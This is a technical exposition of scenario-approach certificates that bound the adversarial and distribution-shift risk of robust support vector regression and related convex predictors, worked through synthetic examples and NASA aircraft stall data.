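Probability, over training sets, that ε_low(k_A) ≤ Risk_A(θ*) ≤ ε_up(k_A) is at least 1 − β.

The functions come from the same polynomial equation as before and depend only on N and β. If Â contains shifts outside A, the upper bound still holds with probability at least 1 − β, but the lower bound does not.

An example with a known distribution illustrates both results. We draw 500 numbers uniformly from [0, 1] and fit the relaxed interval with ρ = 0.044. Eleven numbers lie outside the interval at each end and one lies on each edge, so the ordinary count is 24. Training with Â = {−0.1, 0, 0.1} extends the interval by 0.1 at each end, because every constraint tightens by 0.1. The table gives the bounds at β = 0.0001 for several combinations of Â and A. When A contains only the shift 0, the risk is the ordinary risk.

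| Training perturbations Â | Adversarial region A | Count k_A | Lower bound | Upper bound | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | about 124 | about 16% | about 35% | 24.8% |
| −0.1, 0, 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 24 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0 | 24 | none | 10.8% | practically 0 |

In the second row, an adversary attacks an ordinary interval. About 100 training points lie inside it but within 0.1 of an edge, so the adversary can push them out. In the third row, robust training brings the adversarial risk back down to 4.8%, but the interval is about 1.15 wide instead of 0.95.

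The last row shows why the lower bound fails when Â is not inside A. The widened interval covers practically all of [0, 1], so a new unaltered number almost never falls outside it. But 24 training points have an altered version outside the interval or on its edge. Putting that count into ε_low would give a false lower bound of 1.6%.

In general, the proof gives upper and lower bounds on the probability V that the predictor fails on at least one version of a new point in A or Â. If Â lies inside A, V is the adversarial risk. Otherwise, V also counts points on which the predictor fails only for versions that no adversary would present, so it can be larger than the adversarial risk. An upper bound on V is then still an upper bound on the risk, but a lower bound on V may not be a lower bound on the risk.

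A common use is to check how a robustly trained predictor performs without attacks. This means setting A = {0} while Â contains other shifts, so the theory gives only an upper bound, which can be loose.

### Getting a lower bound back by subtraction

Carè and colleagues found in 2026 that a lower bound can sometimes be recovered. Their setting has no adversary, but the user designs a solution for one criterion and then asks how often it will meet another. The two criteria are separated in the same way as Â and A.

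One example concerns a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft, designed from 2,000 possible values of its uncertain parameters. The design guaranteed a running cost of at most 12.04 in all 2,000 cases, four of which determined the solution. In 71 cases, the controller broke a stricter condition that guarantees a cost of at most 80% of 12.04. Adding the four cases that determined the solution gives a count of at most 75, so the probability of exceeding the lower cost was at most 6.94%, with β = 10⁻⁷.

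The subtraction applies when the second criterion is not simply a stricter version of the first. In adversarial terms, a new point that makes the predictor fail on A or Â makes it fail on A, on Â, or on both. Hence V is at most Risk_A plus the probability of failing on Â, and

Risk_A ≥ V − (probability of failing on Â).

The right side is at least the lower bound for V minus the upper bound for failures on Â. Each bound is wrong with probability at most β, so the result holds with probability at least 1 − 2β. If N = 500, β = 0.0001, the full count is 67 and the count with Â alone is 7, the adversarial risk is at least 7.2% − 5.3% = 1.9%. For the last row of the table, the method gives no useful lower bound because both counts are 24.

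Carè and colleagues used the subtraction in designing a controller for an inverted pendulum. Eight of their 2,000 cases determined the controller, and another 191 met the design criterion but failed the requirement they cared about, which was how quickly and smoothly the pendulum settles. The lower bound on the risk of such a failure was 6.71% − 1.64% = 5.07%, and the upper bound was about 14%.

### How the result contains the earlier theorem

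If both A and Â contain only the zero shift, the only version of each data point is the point itself. Conditions 1 and 3 then both mean that the predictor fails on the point, and condition 2 means that the point lies on the boundary. The adversarial complexity equals the ordinary complexity k, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk, and the theorem is identical to the one for relaxed programs.

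For any other choice of A and Â, only the count changes. The predictor does not depend on A, so the user can certify one predictor against several regions without retraining it. Enlarging A can only add data points to the count, through condition 1, so the bounds rise with the strength of the attack.

### The proof

The proof relies on a general theorem in Garatti and Campi for decision rules with three properties: the order of the data does not matter, adding points that the decision handles leaves it unchanged, and adding a point that it does not handle changes it. Here, a decision handles a point if the predictor fails on none of the point's versions in A or Â.

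Taking the trained predictor θ* as the decision breaks the third property. Suppose ordinary training gives the interval [3, 14], the adversary can shift a number by up to 2.5, and we add the number 12. The adversary can move 12 to 14.5, which is outside the interval, so the decision fails on the new number. But 12 itself is inside the interval, so training on all six numbers gives [3, 14] again and the decision does not change.

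Campi and colleagues restore the property by redefining the decision as the pair (θ*, L), where L is the list of training points that θ* does not handle. For the five numbers, the decision is the interval [3, 14] with the list 3, 5, 14. Adding 12 leaves the interval the same but changes the list to 3, 5, 12, 14, so the decision changes. The list has to record repetitions, because otherwise adding a second 12 would not change it. Carè and colleagues attach only the length of the list, which is simpler still.

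The pair has all three properties:

- The order of the data affects neither the solution of the program nor the list.
- Suppose that θ* handles all the new points. Their constraints then hold with ξ_i = 0, so they add nothing to the objective at θ*. They can only raise the objective elsewhere, so θ* remains the solution. The list stays the same because no new point belongs on it.
- Suppose that θ* does not handle some new point. Either training on the enlarged data gives a different predictor, or it gives θ* again and the point joins the list. The pair changes in both cases.

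The next step is to count the support elements, which are the data points whose removal changes the pair. There are three kinds of data point to consider.

If the predictor handles a point and all the point's versions in Â lie strictly inside the boundary, the point is not a support element. Its constraints are inactive at the solution, and removing inactive constraints from a convex program does not move the optimum. Removing the point therefore leaves the list of support elements unchanged.

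A point is always a support element if the predictor fails on some version of it in A or Â, because removing the point changes the predictor or shortens the list. In the example, removing 5 leaves [3, 14] unchanged but shortens the list.

The remaining points are those that the predictor handles but that have a version in Â exactly on the boundary. They are support elements with probability one. If removing such a point did not change the predictor, the other N − 1 points alone would determine the predictor, and the removed point, drawn independently of them, would have a version exactly on the boundary. Non-accumulation gives this event probability zero.

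The support elements are therefore exactly the points that meet one of the three conditions, and their number is k_A. They are also enough to rebuild the pair. Dropping all the other points removes only constraints that do not touch the solution, and every point on the list is a support element. This is the non-degeneracy that the general theorem requires for its lower bound, and the theorem now gives

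Probability, over training sets, that ε_low(k_A) ≤ V ≤ ε_up(k_A) is at least 1 − β.

Replacing V by the adversarial risk, as described above, finishes the proof.

The formula for the average risk of a relaxed program also carries over, with V and k_A in place of the ordinary risk and count:

average V with N points = (average of k_A with N + 1 points) / (N + 1).

For the robust interval in the table, the count is 24, again with 501 points, and 24/501 gives the 4.8% in the last column.

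### What the theorem assumes about the data

The data must still be independent draws from one distribution. The only other condition on the distribution is non-accumulation, which now applies to the training perturbations. For any fixed predictor, the probability that a new data point has a version in Â exactly on the boundary must be zero. There is no such condition on A, because versions outside Â cannot constrain the predictor.

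For support vector regression, the earlier density condition on the output y is still enough. A given shift puts a data point on the edge of the band for only two values of y, so M shifts do so for at most 2M values, which have total probability zero because y has a density. This argument requires Â to be finite. If Â contained every shift from −0.1 to 0.1, any point within 0.1 of an edge would have a shifted version exactly on it, and the condition as stated would fail.

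Rounded readings can violate the non-accumulation assumption, just as they can without an adversary. A user who needs only an upper bound can then use the one-sided theorem of Carè and colleagues, which holds for any distribution. The bound depends on the size of the smallest subset of the data that reproduces both the solution and the number of failures. Using a larger subset that also reproduces both gives a looser but still valid bound.

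### Attacks that the certificate does not cover

The user chooses the region A, and the data cannot confirm that choice. If an adversary can make larger changes than A allows, the certificate does not apply to those attacks. The user also has to fix A before looking at the data. Trying many regions and then reporting the largest one with an acceptable bound makes the reported bound more likely to be wrong, because each region tried adds another chance of error.

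The remedy is to fix a list of regions in advance. The β values of the certificates add up, so 20 regions with a total β of 0.0001 need β = 0.000005 each, which raises the bounds only slightly. When the regions are nested, each region's bound also holds for every smaller region, so the user can choose any attack strength afterwards and use the bound for the next larger region on the list.

The adversary may choose how to perturb a data point, but the point itself must still be drawn from the distribution. A spammer who writes messages from scratch does not fit this description, unless each message is a small alteration of one that would have been drawn from the distribution. Shifts in the distribution itself need a separate term in the bound.

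The scenario approach mostly does not cover attacks on the training data. Campi and colleagues describe one exception, in which a fixed rule has moved every training point by at most h. The user sees only the corrupted points, but since the rule treats each point separately, these are still independent draws from a single distribution. The user can therefore train on them, take A to be a ball of radius h, and certify the adversarial risk. A new clean point lies within h of its corrupted version, so if the predictor fails on the clean point, it fails somewhere in the ball around the corrupted one. The upper bound on the adversarial risk is therefore also an upper bound on the risk for clean data.

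The exception does not cover an attacker who studies the whole data set before choosing which points to change, because the corrupted points then depend on one another and the theorem no longer applies. The exception also does not cover an attacker who inserts invented records, because these need not lie near any genuine data point.

### Beyond regression

The proof does not use the formula for the band, so Campi and colleagues state both results for convex relaxed programs in general. The data points can be vectors, images or whole waveforms such as electrocardiograms, and f may depend on them in any way.

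The general version covers bands whose width varies with the input, and methods for detecting outliers, such as support vector data description, which encloses the data in a ball. Campi and colleagues imagine applying this method to photographs of traffic warning signs, taken in a room from various angles, so that a driverless car can recognise the signs. The region A would then contain the versions of each photograph in which, for example, someone has put a sticker on the sign. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new sign has a version in A that the car fails to recognise.

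Without a kernel, the adversary's best move against a ball is easy to find, as it is for a band around a straight line. If the adversary can shift a point by up to r, it can push the point outside the ball when the point's distance from the centre plus r exceeds the radius. With a kernel, the ball can have a complicated shape in the original space, so checking condition 1 requires a separate computation.

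### The gap for classification labels

Support vector machines fit the general program, but their labels violate non-accumulation, with or without an adversary. Perturbing the inputs cannot restore it. When w = 0, the classifier's output does not depend on the input, so a point on the boundary stays there however its input changes.

Campi and colleagues expect the earlier repair, which adds a vanishing random number to each constraint, to work under adversarial perturbation too. They do not carry it out, so the two-sided theorem is unproved for support vector machines.

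Classifiers that minimise the number of training errors are further from being covered. Their f is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the program is not convex. Under condition 2, every correctly classified point would also count as lying on the boundary, since f = 0 there. Campi and colleagues hope to cover these classifiers with Garatti and Campi's later work on non-convex problems.

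The upper bound for support vector machines holds without the repair, because the one-sided theorem of Carè and colleagues does not require non-accumulation. The user takes the compressed set that gives the ordinary bound and adds every remaining training point with a version in A that the classifier mislabels. This gives an upper bound on the probability that an adversary can make the classifier mislabel a new point.

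For a linear classifier and small perturbations of the input, the last step adds nothing. Shifting the input by up to r lowers a point's score y(⟨w, u⟩ − b) by at most r‖w‖, so the adversary can cause a wrong label only if the score is at most r‖w‖. If r is less than 1/‖w‖, every such point scores below 1, so it violates its constraint and is already counted.

The ordinary upper bound on the risk of a support vector machine therefore also holds when an attacker can move each input by any distance less than 1/‖w‖, the distance from the decision boundary to the edge of the margin. The user can compute this distance from the trained classifier without lowering the confidence level, because the bound applies to the probability of a score below 1 whatever the value of w.

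That bound is loose because it also counts points that are labelled correctly but lie close enough to the dividing line for an adversary to push them across. In the earlier example with two normally distributed classes, the classifier with w = 4 mislabels only 2.3% of new points, but 6.7% break their constraints. An adversary who can shift each input by just under 0.25 can get nearly all of that 6.7% mislabelled. With w = 1, 50% of new points break their constraints, and a shift of almost 1 can get nearly all of them mislabelled.

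## Applying the adversarial certificate: procedure and two worked cases

To certify a predictor against attacks, the user works through six steps.

1. Describe the adversarial region A around each data point. The description has to come from knowledge outside the training set, such as a sensor's error range or a study of how repeated experiments differ.
2. Choose the training perturbations Â, usually the zero shift and a few shifts out to the edge of A. If they all lie inside A, the certificate will include a lower bound.
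3. Solve the relaxed program with all M versions of all N data points.
4. For each training point, test whether the trained predictor handles its whole region.
5. Count the training points that fail this test, plus any others that have a version in Â on or beyond the predictor's boundary.
6. Put this count, β and the number N of original data points into ε_low and ε_up.

Step 4 is the hard one, because a region usually contains infinitely many versions.

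### Testing whether a region fits inside a band

Suppose the region around a training point is a ball of radius r, which means all pairs (u, y) within distance r of the point, measured in any chosen norm. Campi and colleagues test such a region by finding the largest ball around the point that fits inside the band. If the training point lies outside the band, it fails at once. Otherwise, the user finds the nearest point on the band's upper edge and the nearest point on its lower edge. The closer of the two is called the critical point, and its distance r* from the training point is the radius of the largest ball that fits. The original ball therefore fits exactly when r ≤ r*.

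For a band around a straight line, each search minimises a distance subject to one linear constraint. This is a small convex problem, so a solver finds the true minimum. There is also a formula, which extends the earlier one for shifts of Euclidean length r to any norm. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) contains a proof that, when an adversary can shift the input by up to r, the largest possible error is

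|y − ⟨w, u⟩ − b| + r‖w‖_*,

where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of ⟨w, d⟩ over all shifts d of length at most 1. If the adversary can also shift the output, the same formula applies to the longer vector (w, −1), and

r* = (γ − |y − ⟨w, u⟩ − b|) / ‖(w, −1)‖_*.

The dual norm depends on how the user measures the size of a shift. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) states that the Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the adversary can instead move every coordinate by up to r at once, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the components.

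For example, take the band of half-width 0.5 around the line 0.75u and the training point (2, 1.7). The line passes through 1.5 at u = 2, so the point is 0.2 above the line and 0.3 below the upper edge. If the adversary can move only the input, r* is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. If the region is a disk, r* is 0.3/1.25 = 0.24, because the vector (0.75, −1) has length 1.25. If the region is a square that reaches r in each direction, r* is 0.3/1.75, or about 0.17. A disk of radius 0.2 therefore fits inside the band, but the square that encloses this disk does not.

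With a kernel, the edges of the band are curves and the searches may no longer be convex. A solver can then stop at a boundary point that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest overall. This makes r* too large, so the test can pass a region that extends outside the band. Some predictors avoid this problem. With Bernstein polynomial features, for instance, sum-of-squares optimisation finds the true minimum.

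If no exact method works, the user can check a grid of points in each region. Checking one point takes little compute, but a grid with ten values per coordinate has 1,000 points for three coordinates and 10²⁰ for twenty. A grid can also miss a failure between its points. The count and the upper bound are then too low, as they are when a search stops too early.

A stricter test avoids this error. Let L be a limit on how steep the centre curve can be, and let η be the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest grid point. Between grid points, f can rise by at most η√(1 + L²), so the user passes a training point only if f ≤ −η√(1 + L²) at every grid point of its region. The resulting count is never too low, so it is safe for the upper bound, and the plain grid count is safe for the lower bound. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−|u − u′|²/σ²), the user can compute L = √2‖w‖/σ from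 the trained predictor. The curve is often much flatter than this limit allows, and the test then requires a finer grid than the curve's actual slope would.

### Five bands around 500 noisy points

Campi and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on 500 synthetic input-output pairs, which follow the sinc function with input-dependent noise. The adversary can move each pair anywhere within a disk of radius |cos(3u/2 + π/3)|/20, where u is the input. The radius is at most 0.05 and is zero at some inputs.

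The five fitted bands use a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 and τ = 0.001. The ordinary bands are trained only on the unaltered points. The robust bands are trained on five versions of each point: the centre of its disk and the disk's top, bottom, left and right points. The outer design places the four outer points at 1.5 times the disk's radius from its centre. The diamond with corners at these points contains the whole disk, so a straight band trained this way would be safe. These bands are curved, so the containment test is still necessary.

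With β = 0.0001, the results were as follows.

| Band | ρ | Half-width γ | Ordinary count | Bounds on ordinary risk | Adversarial count | Bounds on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.3765 | 7 | 0 to 5.5% | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.1998 | 21 | 1.3% to 9.9% | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
| Robust | 4 | 0.4256 | 3 | at most 3.9% | 7 | 0 to 5.5% |
| Robust | 0.05 | 0.2472 | 25 | at most 11% | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |
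| Outer design | 4 | 0.4596 | 4 | at most 4.4% | 4 | at most 4.4% |

As in ordinary support vector regression, at most 1/ρ training points can have a version in Â outside the band, where ρ is the penalty weight. With ρ = 4 this limit is less than one, so the band contains every version in Â of every training point. With ρ = 0.05 the limit is 20, and each of the two bands trained with this value has 19 such points.

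At ρ = 4, robust training widens the band by 13%, lowers the adversarial count from 24 to 7 and halves the upper bound on the adversarial risk. The half-width grows by 0.049, almost exactly the largest disk radius. The outer design is another 8% wider, and all 500 disks fit inside it. Its count of 4 comes entirely from points with an inflated version on the band's edge. Its upper bound falls to 4.4%, but it has no lower bound because the inflated versions lie outside A.

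Lowering ρ to 0.05 in the robust design narrows the band by 42%, from 0.4256 to 0.2472. (Campi and colleagues report a reduction of about 58%, but that is the share of the width that remains.) However, another 25 disks stick out of the band, and the upper bound rises from 5.5% to 13%. This robust band is about a third narrower than the ordinary band with ρ = 4, and its adversarial certificate is almost as good, at 13% compared with 11%.

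The robust band with ρ = 4 also shows how a coarse grid can mislead. All five training versions of every data point are inside the band or on its edge. A user who tested each disk only at those five points would find no failures and count only the 3 data points with a version on the edge, which gives a bound of 3.9%. The exact test finds that 7 disks stick out of the band, so the correct bound is 5.5%. Those 3 data points are among the 7, because a sloping edge that passes through the top or bottom point of a disk also cuts off part of the disk.

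In the table, the upper bound on the ordinary risk at ρ = 0.05 is higher for the robust band (11%) than for the ordinary one (9.9%), although the robust band is 24% wider. The robust band's bound is loose because its count also includes points that fail only in an altered version, so the higher bound does not mean that robust training made the predictor worse on unaltered data.

Second, a lower upper bound does not prove a lower risk. At ρ = 4, the adversarial risk is between 1.6% and 11% for the ordinary band and between 0 and 5.5% for the robust one. These ranges overlap, so the ordinary band could be the safer of the two. The ordinary band with ρ = 0.05 has an adversarial risk of at least 7.2%, so the certificates show that it is riskier than the robust band with ρ = 4 and the outer design. The ranges of every other pair of bands overlap.

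### The curve of risk against attack strength

The disks in this example have a fixed size, but a user seldom knows exactly how strong an attack will be. Campi and colleagues therefore keep the predictor fixed and scale every region by the attack strength λ. With λ = 0 there is no attack, with λ = 1 the region is A as the user described it, and with λ = 2 every shift can be twice as large.

For ball-shaped regions, the containment test already provides the numbers needed to compute the certificate at every strength λ. A training point whose region has radius r, and whose largest fitting ball has radius r*, fails once λ exceeds r*/r. Sorting the training points by this ratio gives the adversarial count at every λ, and applying ε_low and ε_up to these counts gives curves of the lower and upper risk bounds.

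The table gives two points on each curve. For the two bands with ρ = 0.05, the upper bounds are:

| Attack strength λ | Ordinary band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 22% | 13% |

The curves therefore cross somewhere between no attack and the expected one, and the ordinary band has the better certificate only against weak attacks. The ordinary band has a lower bound at every attack strength, because the region always includes the zero shift. The robust band has no lower bound below λ = 1, where its training perturbations lie outside the shrunken disks. The caption of the plot in Campi and colleagues' paper mistakenly assigns the missing lower bound to the ordinary band.

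A user can read the curve in either direction. Someone who tolerates a risk of 15% can look up the strongest attack for which the bound stays below 15%. A sudden jump in the curve means that many training points start to fail at nearly the same attack strength, so a slightly stronger attack than expected could cause many more failures.

Anyone who picks a strength from the curve has to divide β among all the strengths computed, as with any list of regions. With 20 strengths and a total β of 0.0001, the upper bound for N = 500 and a count of 67 rises from 21.8% to 23.0%.

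Each upper bound also holds for weaker attacks, and each lower bound also holds for stronger ones. The user can therefore draw the two curves as staircases that hold simultaneously at every attack strength, and then pick any strength from them.

Carè and colleagues tested this construction on a related problem with no adversary. They used 1,000 possible versions of an uncertain system to choose a sequence of five inputs that steers it towards a target. They bounded the probability that the final distance from the target is below each of 100 levels. Each level had β = 10⁻⁷, so the bounds on the whole distribution hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁵. They did this for one design that met the constraint in all 1,000 cases and for another that broke it in 18. In both cases, the distribution they measured on 100,000 new versions of the system lay between the bounds.

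### Predicting lift as an aircraft stalls

Campi and colleagues also tested the method on real flight data from NASA's Langley Research Center, where one of them, Luis Crespo, works. Loss of control in flight is the largest category of fatal commercial jet accidents worldwide. To study it, NASA flew a remotely piloted twin-turbine model built at 5.5% of full size and scaled so that its motion represents that of a large aircraft.

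The data come from 16 nominally identical flights. In each, the pilot gradually raised the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) until the aircraft stalled, then recovered. The predictor takes the angle of attack and the sideslip angle and returns a band for the lift coefficient, a standard measure of how much lift the aircraft produces. NASA wants such bands, with a measure of their reliability, to assess flight controllers and autopilots and to make simulators more realistic.

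The nominally identical flights varied considerably, and this variation serves as the adversary. Earlier studies had found that the differences between points from different flights typically lie within an ellipsoid that extends 0.2 in angle of attack, 0.5 + 0.5|ψ| in sideslip angle ψ, and 0.02 in lift coefficient. This ellipsoid is the region A. Its size depends on the data point, which the general form of the theorem allows.

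Campi and colleagues used 12 flights for training and held back the other four. From the 36,006 data points in the 12 training flights, they drew N = 1,350 at random. They used fourth-order polynomial features and a large ρ, so that the band contained every training point. They trained the robust band on 15 points from the surface of each ellipsoid. Because the edges of the bands were polynomials, the containment test could find the true critical points.

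There were two test sets, each with 5,000 points. One came from the remaining points of the 12 training flights and the other from the four flights held back. With β = 0.0001, the results were:

| | Ordinary band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Ordinary count | 16 | 14 |
| Bounds on ordinary risk | 0.27% to 3.17% | at most 2.93% |
| Observed failures, same 12 flights | 1.36% | 0.20% |
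| Adversarial count | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Observed failures, 4 held-back flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |
| Four times the held-back rate | 7.68% | 1.36% |

The robust band is 18% wider than the ordinary band, and its upper bound on the adversarial risk is about a quarter as large. The ordinary band contains every training point, but for 108 of them (8%), part of the ellipsoid lies outside the band or the point itself is on the edge. Robust training reduces this number to 14. The same 14 points make up the robust band's ordinary count, so each has a training version on the edge of the band.

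### How far the flight data validate the certificate

Both rates observed on the test points from the 12 training flights are consistent with the ordinary certificate. This checks the certificate only on new points from those flights and does not test it on new flights. Drawing 1,350 of the 36,006 readings at random gives an approximately independent sample, but only from the pool formed by those 12 flights. The certificate therefore covers another random point from that pool, which may lie very close to a training point.

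A certificate for new flights would have to treat each flight as one data point, so N would be 12. At β = 0.0001, it could not certify a risk below 54% even for the simplest kind of predictor, one that a single flight determines, because 0.46¹² is about 0.0001. Campi and colleagues instead assume that the ellipsoids cover the new flights. The adversarial bound does not cover a point from a new flight that lies outside the ellipsoid of every point it could have come from. The studies found only that the ellipsoids typically contain the deviations. If those studies also used the training flights, the region would depend on the data, which the theorem does not allow.

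The four held-back flights test the adversarial certificate indirectly. Each test point shows only one version, whereas the adversarial risk accounts for every version in the region, so the observed failure rate should be lower than the adversarial risk. For the ordinary band, the observed rate is 1.92%, which is below the lower bound of 4.8%.

To make the numbers comparable, Campi and colleagues imagined sorting the test points into groups of four, one from each held-back flight, and treating each group as four draws from the same ellipsoid. A group would fail if any of its points fell outside the band. They could not form such groups, so they multiplied the observed rate by four. As they acknowledge, this overstates the risk when several points in a group fail together, and understates it because four draws cannot represent all the points in an ellipsoid. They hoped the two errors would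 roughly cancel.

The resulting estimates, 7.68% and 1.36%, lie within the certified ranges, but the test is weak. For the ordinary band, any multiplier from 2.5 to 6.25 would have given an estimate within the bounds. The multiplier of four reflects only the number of flights held back. With two held-back flights and the same failure rate, the same reasoning would have given 3.84%, below the lower bound.

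If the ellipsoids describe the differences between flights, the failure rate on new flights should be no higher than the upper bound on the adversarial risk. The observed rates of 1.92% and 0.34% support this, as they are well below the upper bounds of 12.0% and 2.93%. However, the ordinary band's 1.92% is also within the bounds on its ordinary risk, so the new flights were not different enough to show that the adversarial certificate was needed. The 5,000 test points also come from only four flights, and another four might have given a noticeably different rate.

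The 5,000 spare points from the 12 flights would have allowed a more direct test of the theorem, because they are new points from the training distribution, which is what the adversarial risk concerns. Running the containment test on each point's ellipsoid would have estimated the ordinary band's adversarial risk to within about one percentage point, with no multiplier. This would have checked the bounds of 4.8% and 12.0%, but not whether the ellipsoids describe how one flight differs from the next.

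## Certifying for data from a different distribution

The aircraft certificates cover new flights only if the ellipsoids do, and often nobody can guarantee that. For example, an engineer who trains a predictor on a simulator may know that the simulator is accurate on average but not how wrong it can be in a single case. Campi and colleagues show that the adversarial certificate also helps here, even though there is no adversary. The training data come from a distribution P, and the predictor will be used on data from another distribution P′. The user knows neither distribution, only an upper bound μ on the distance between them.

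### The distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein distance between P and P′ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into P′. The distance from a data point δ to a data point δ′ is d(δ, δ′), and the user chooses d.

If P′ is the same as P except that every number is 0.01 higher, the distance is 0.01. It is also 0.01 if 1% of the mass moves up by 1 and the rest stays in place. A limit on the average therefore allows many small errors or a few large ones.

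The deployment risk is the probability that the predictor fails on a point from P′:

Risk′(θ) = P′{δ′ : f(θ, δ′) > 0}.

### The bound and its proof

Let the adversarial region A around each data point be a ball of radius R, and let k_A be the adversarial complexity for these balls. If the Wasserstein distance between P and P′ is at most μ, then

Probability, over training sets, that Risk′(θ*) ≤ ε_up(k_A) + μ/R is at least 1 − β.

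The user picks the radius R for the calculation, and it does not describe an attack. The choice of Â is still free, so the bound also covers an ordinary predictor.

The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a pairing of P with P′ whose average distance is at most μ. (If no pairing attains the smallest average, choose one as close to it as desired.)
2. Suppose the predictor fails on a deployment point δ′, whose partner in P is δ. If δ′ is within R of δ, it belongs to the ball around δ, so the predictor fails adversarially on δ. The probability of this is at most the adversarial risk, Risk_A(θ).
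3. Otherwise δ′ is farther than R from δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most μ/R, because if a larger share of the mass moved farther than R, the average distance would exceed μ.
4. Adding the two gives Risk′(θ) ≤ Risk_A(θ) + μ/R for every θ. The adversarial certificate bounds Risk_A(θ*) by ε_up(k_A) with probability at least 1 − β.

Only the last step uses the training data, so when the adversarial certificate holds, the bound applies to all distributions within μ of P at once, including one that somebody picks after seeing the predictor. There is no lower bound on the risk, and the deployment data may well be easier than the training data.

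The earlier relaxed interval for 500 uniform numbers had a count of 24 and a certified risk of 10.8%. Suppose β is still 0.0001 and μ = 0.01. About 1,000R additional training points lie inside the interval but within R of an edge, so R = 0.07 gives a count of about 94. This raises the bound from 10.8% to 28% + 14% = 42%, and no other radius gives a much lower one. The worst possible shift would move the 20% of the mass that lies within 0.1 of an edge to just outside the interval, which would raise the true risk from about 5% to about 25%.

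### When the largest movement has a limit

The term μ/R accounts for mass that moves farther than R. If the user knows that no mass has to move farther than some η, setting R = η removes that term, and ε_up(k_A) alone bounds the deployment risk. This condition limits the W∞ distance, which measures the largest movement instead of the average. For the interval with η = 0.01, the count is about 34 and the bound is 13.5%, compared with 42% when the limit of 0.01 applies only to the average.

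*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the W∞ assumption for conformal prediction, where the correction is to add η to the threshold.

### Choosing the radius

A larger R lowers μ/R but raises the count, because more balls extend outside the region the predictor handles. Suppose the share of training points that fail the test grows by c for each unit of R. The part of the bound that depends on R is then roughly cR + μ/R, which is smallest at R = √(μ/c), where it equals 2√(cμ). The amount the shift adds to the bound therefore grows with the square root of μ, so making the simulator a hundred times more accurate reduces this amount only tenfold.

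The user does not know c, so Campi and colleagues suggest trying h values of R and keeping the best bound. The β values add up, as they do for a list of regions, so this bound holds with confidence 1 − hβ. Trying many radii again loosens the bound only slightly. For N = 500 and a count of 44, testing 30 radii instead of one at a total β of 0.001 raises ε_up from about 15.2% to 16.5%.

### The convex hull of random points in a disk

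Campi and colleagues drew 500 points uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and formed the convex hull of those points. The hull fails on any new point outside it. They set μ = 0.001, tried 30 radii from 0.001 to 0.059, and then repeated the experiment with more points and a smaller shift.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Points N | 500 | 2,000 |
| Limit on the shift μ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
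| Radii tried | 30 | 50 |
| Total β | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Best radius R | 0.023 | 0.0061 |
| μ/R | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Bound on deployment risk | 0.2088 | 0.0662 |
| Risk after moving mass to the disk's edge | 0.0719 | 0.0259 |
| Risk after moving mass to just outside the hull | 0.1178 | 0.0374 |

In the first experiment, the bound consists of 0.043 for mass that moves farther than R and 0.165 for the adversarial risk, which corresponds to a count of about 44. The best radius is close to √(μ/c), the value given by the square-root rule. A strip of width R along the inside of the hull's edge contains about 2R of the mass, so c is about 2 and the rule gives a radius of about 0.022.

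The last two rows of the table come from shifts that Campi and colleagues constructed to use all of μ. The first shift empties a thin ring at the edge of the disk, about 0.032 wide for N = 500, and moves its mass onto the edge. Much of that mass was already outside the hull, so moving it doesn't increase the risk. The second shift moves mass from just inside the hull to just outside it, which requires knowing where the hull is. The bound still applies because it covers shifts chosen after training.

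The bound of 0.2088 is 1.8 times the risk of the more damaging shift. Part of the gap comes from the proof, which counts every point within R of the hull's edge as a failure without using any of μ, then uses all of μ to move other points farther than R. In a real shift, both kinds of movement count toward the same μ. A rough calculation with the true distribution gives about 0.14 for Risk_A + μ/R, so the proof accounts for about 0.03 of the gap. The remaining 0.065 arises because the certificate must hold for any P and nearly every training set.

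In this example, Campi and colleagues define f as the distance from a point to the hull, so f is zero everywhere inside it. This is a flaw, because non-accumulation then fails and, by the definition of adversarial complexity, every training point would count. Setting f inside the hull to minus the distance to the edge fixes this. The new f is still convex in θ, and only points on the edge have f = 0, so the numbers in the table are still correct.

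### The earlier result for Wasserstein balls

*Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) had already combined balls around the data with Markov's inequality. It considers data whose distribution drifts over time, for example because a sensor degrades, and assumes a known limit on how far the distribution can move in any given number of time steps. Each data point gets a ball, and older points get larger balls because the distribution has had longer to drift. The solution must satisfy its constraint over the whole ball for all but a chosen share of the data points.

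For a finite set of candidate solutions, Yan and colleagues show how many data points are needed for every accepted candidate to be safe. In one example, there are a million candidates, the tolerable risk is 15%, the user may drop 2% of the balls, and β = 0.0001. If each radius is 20 times the possible drift, the drift accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points, and the formula requires 1,799 data points. For infinite sets of candidates, the user must also know how fast the constraint function can change with the solution.

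Campi and colleagues improve on this with a bound that depends on the observed count, so it is lower when the data turn out to be easy. The bound also applies to any solution of the relaxed program, whereas the earlier theorem covers only solutions that handle whole balls. An engineer can therefore take an existing predictor, trained without considering a shift, and calculate a bound on its deployment risk for various values of μ.

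The earlier theorem allows the user to drop the constraints over some of the balls, although Campi and colleagues describe it as requiring all of them. Unlike their theorem, it also covers training data that drift during collection and problems that are not convex.

### Storing energy in parked cars

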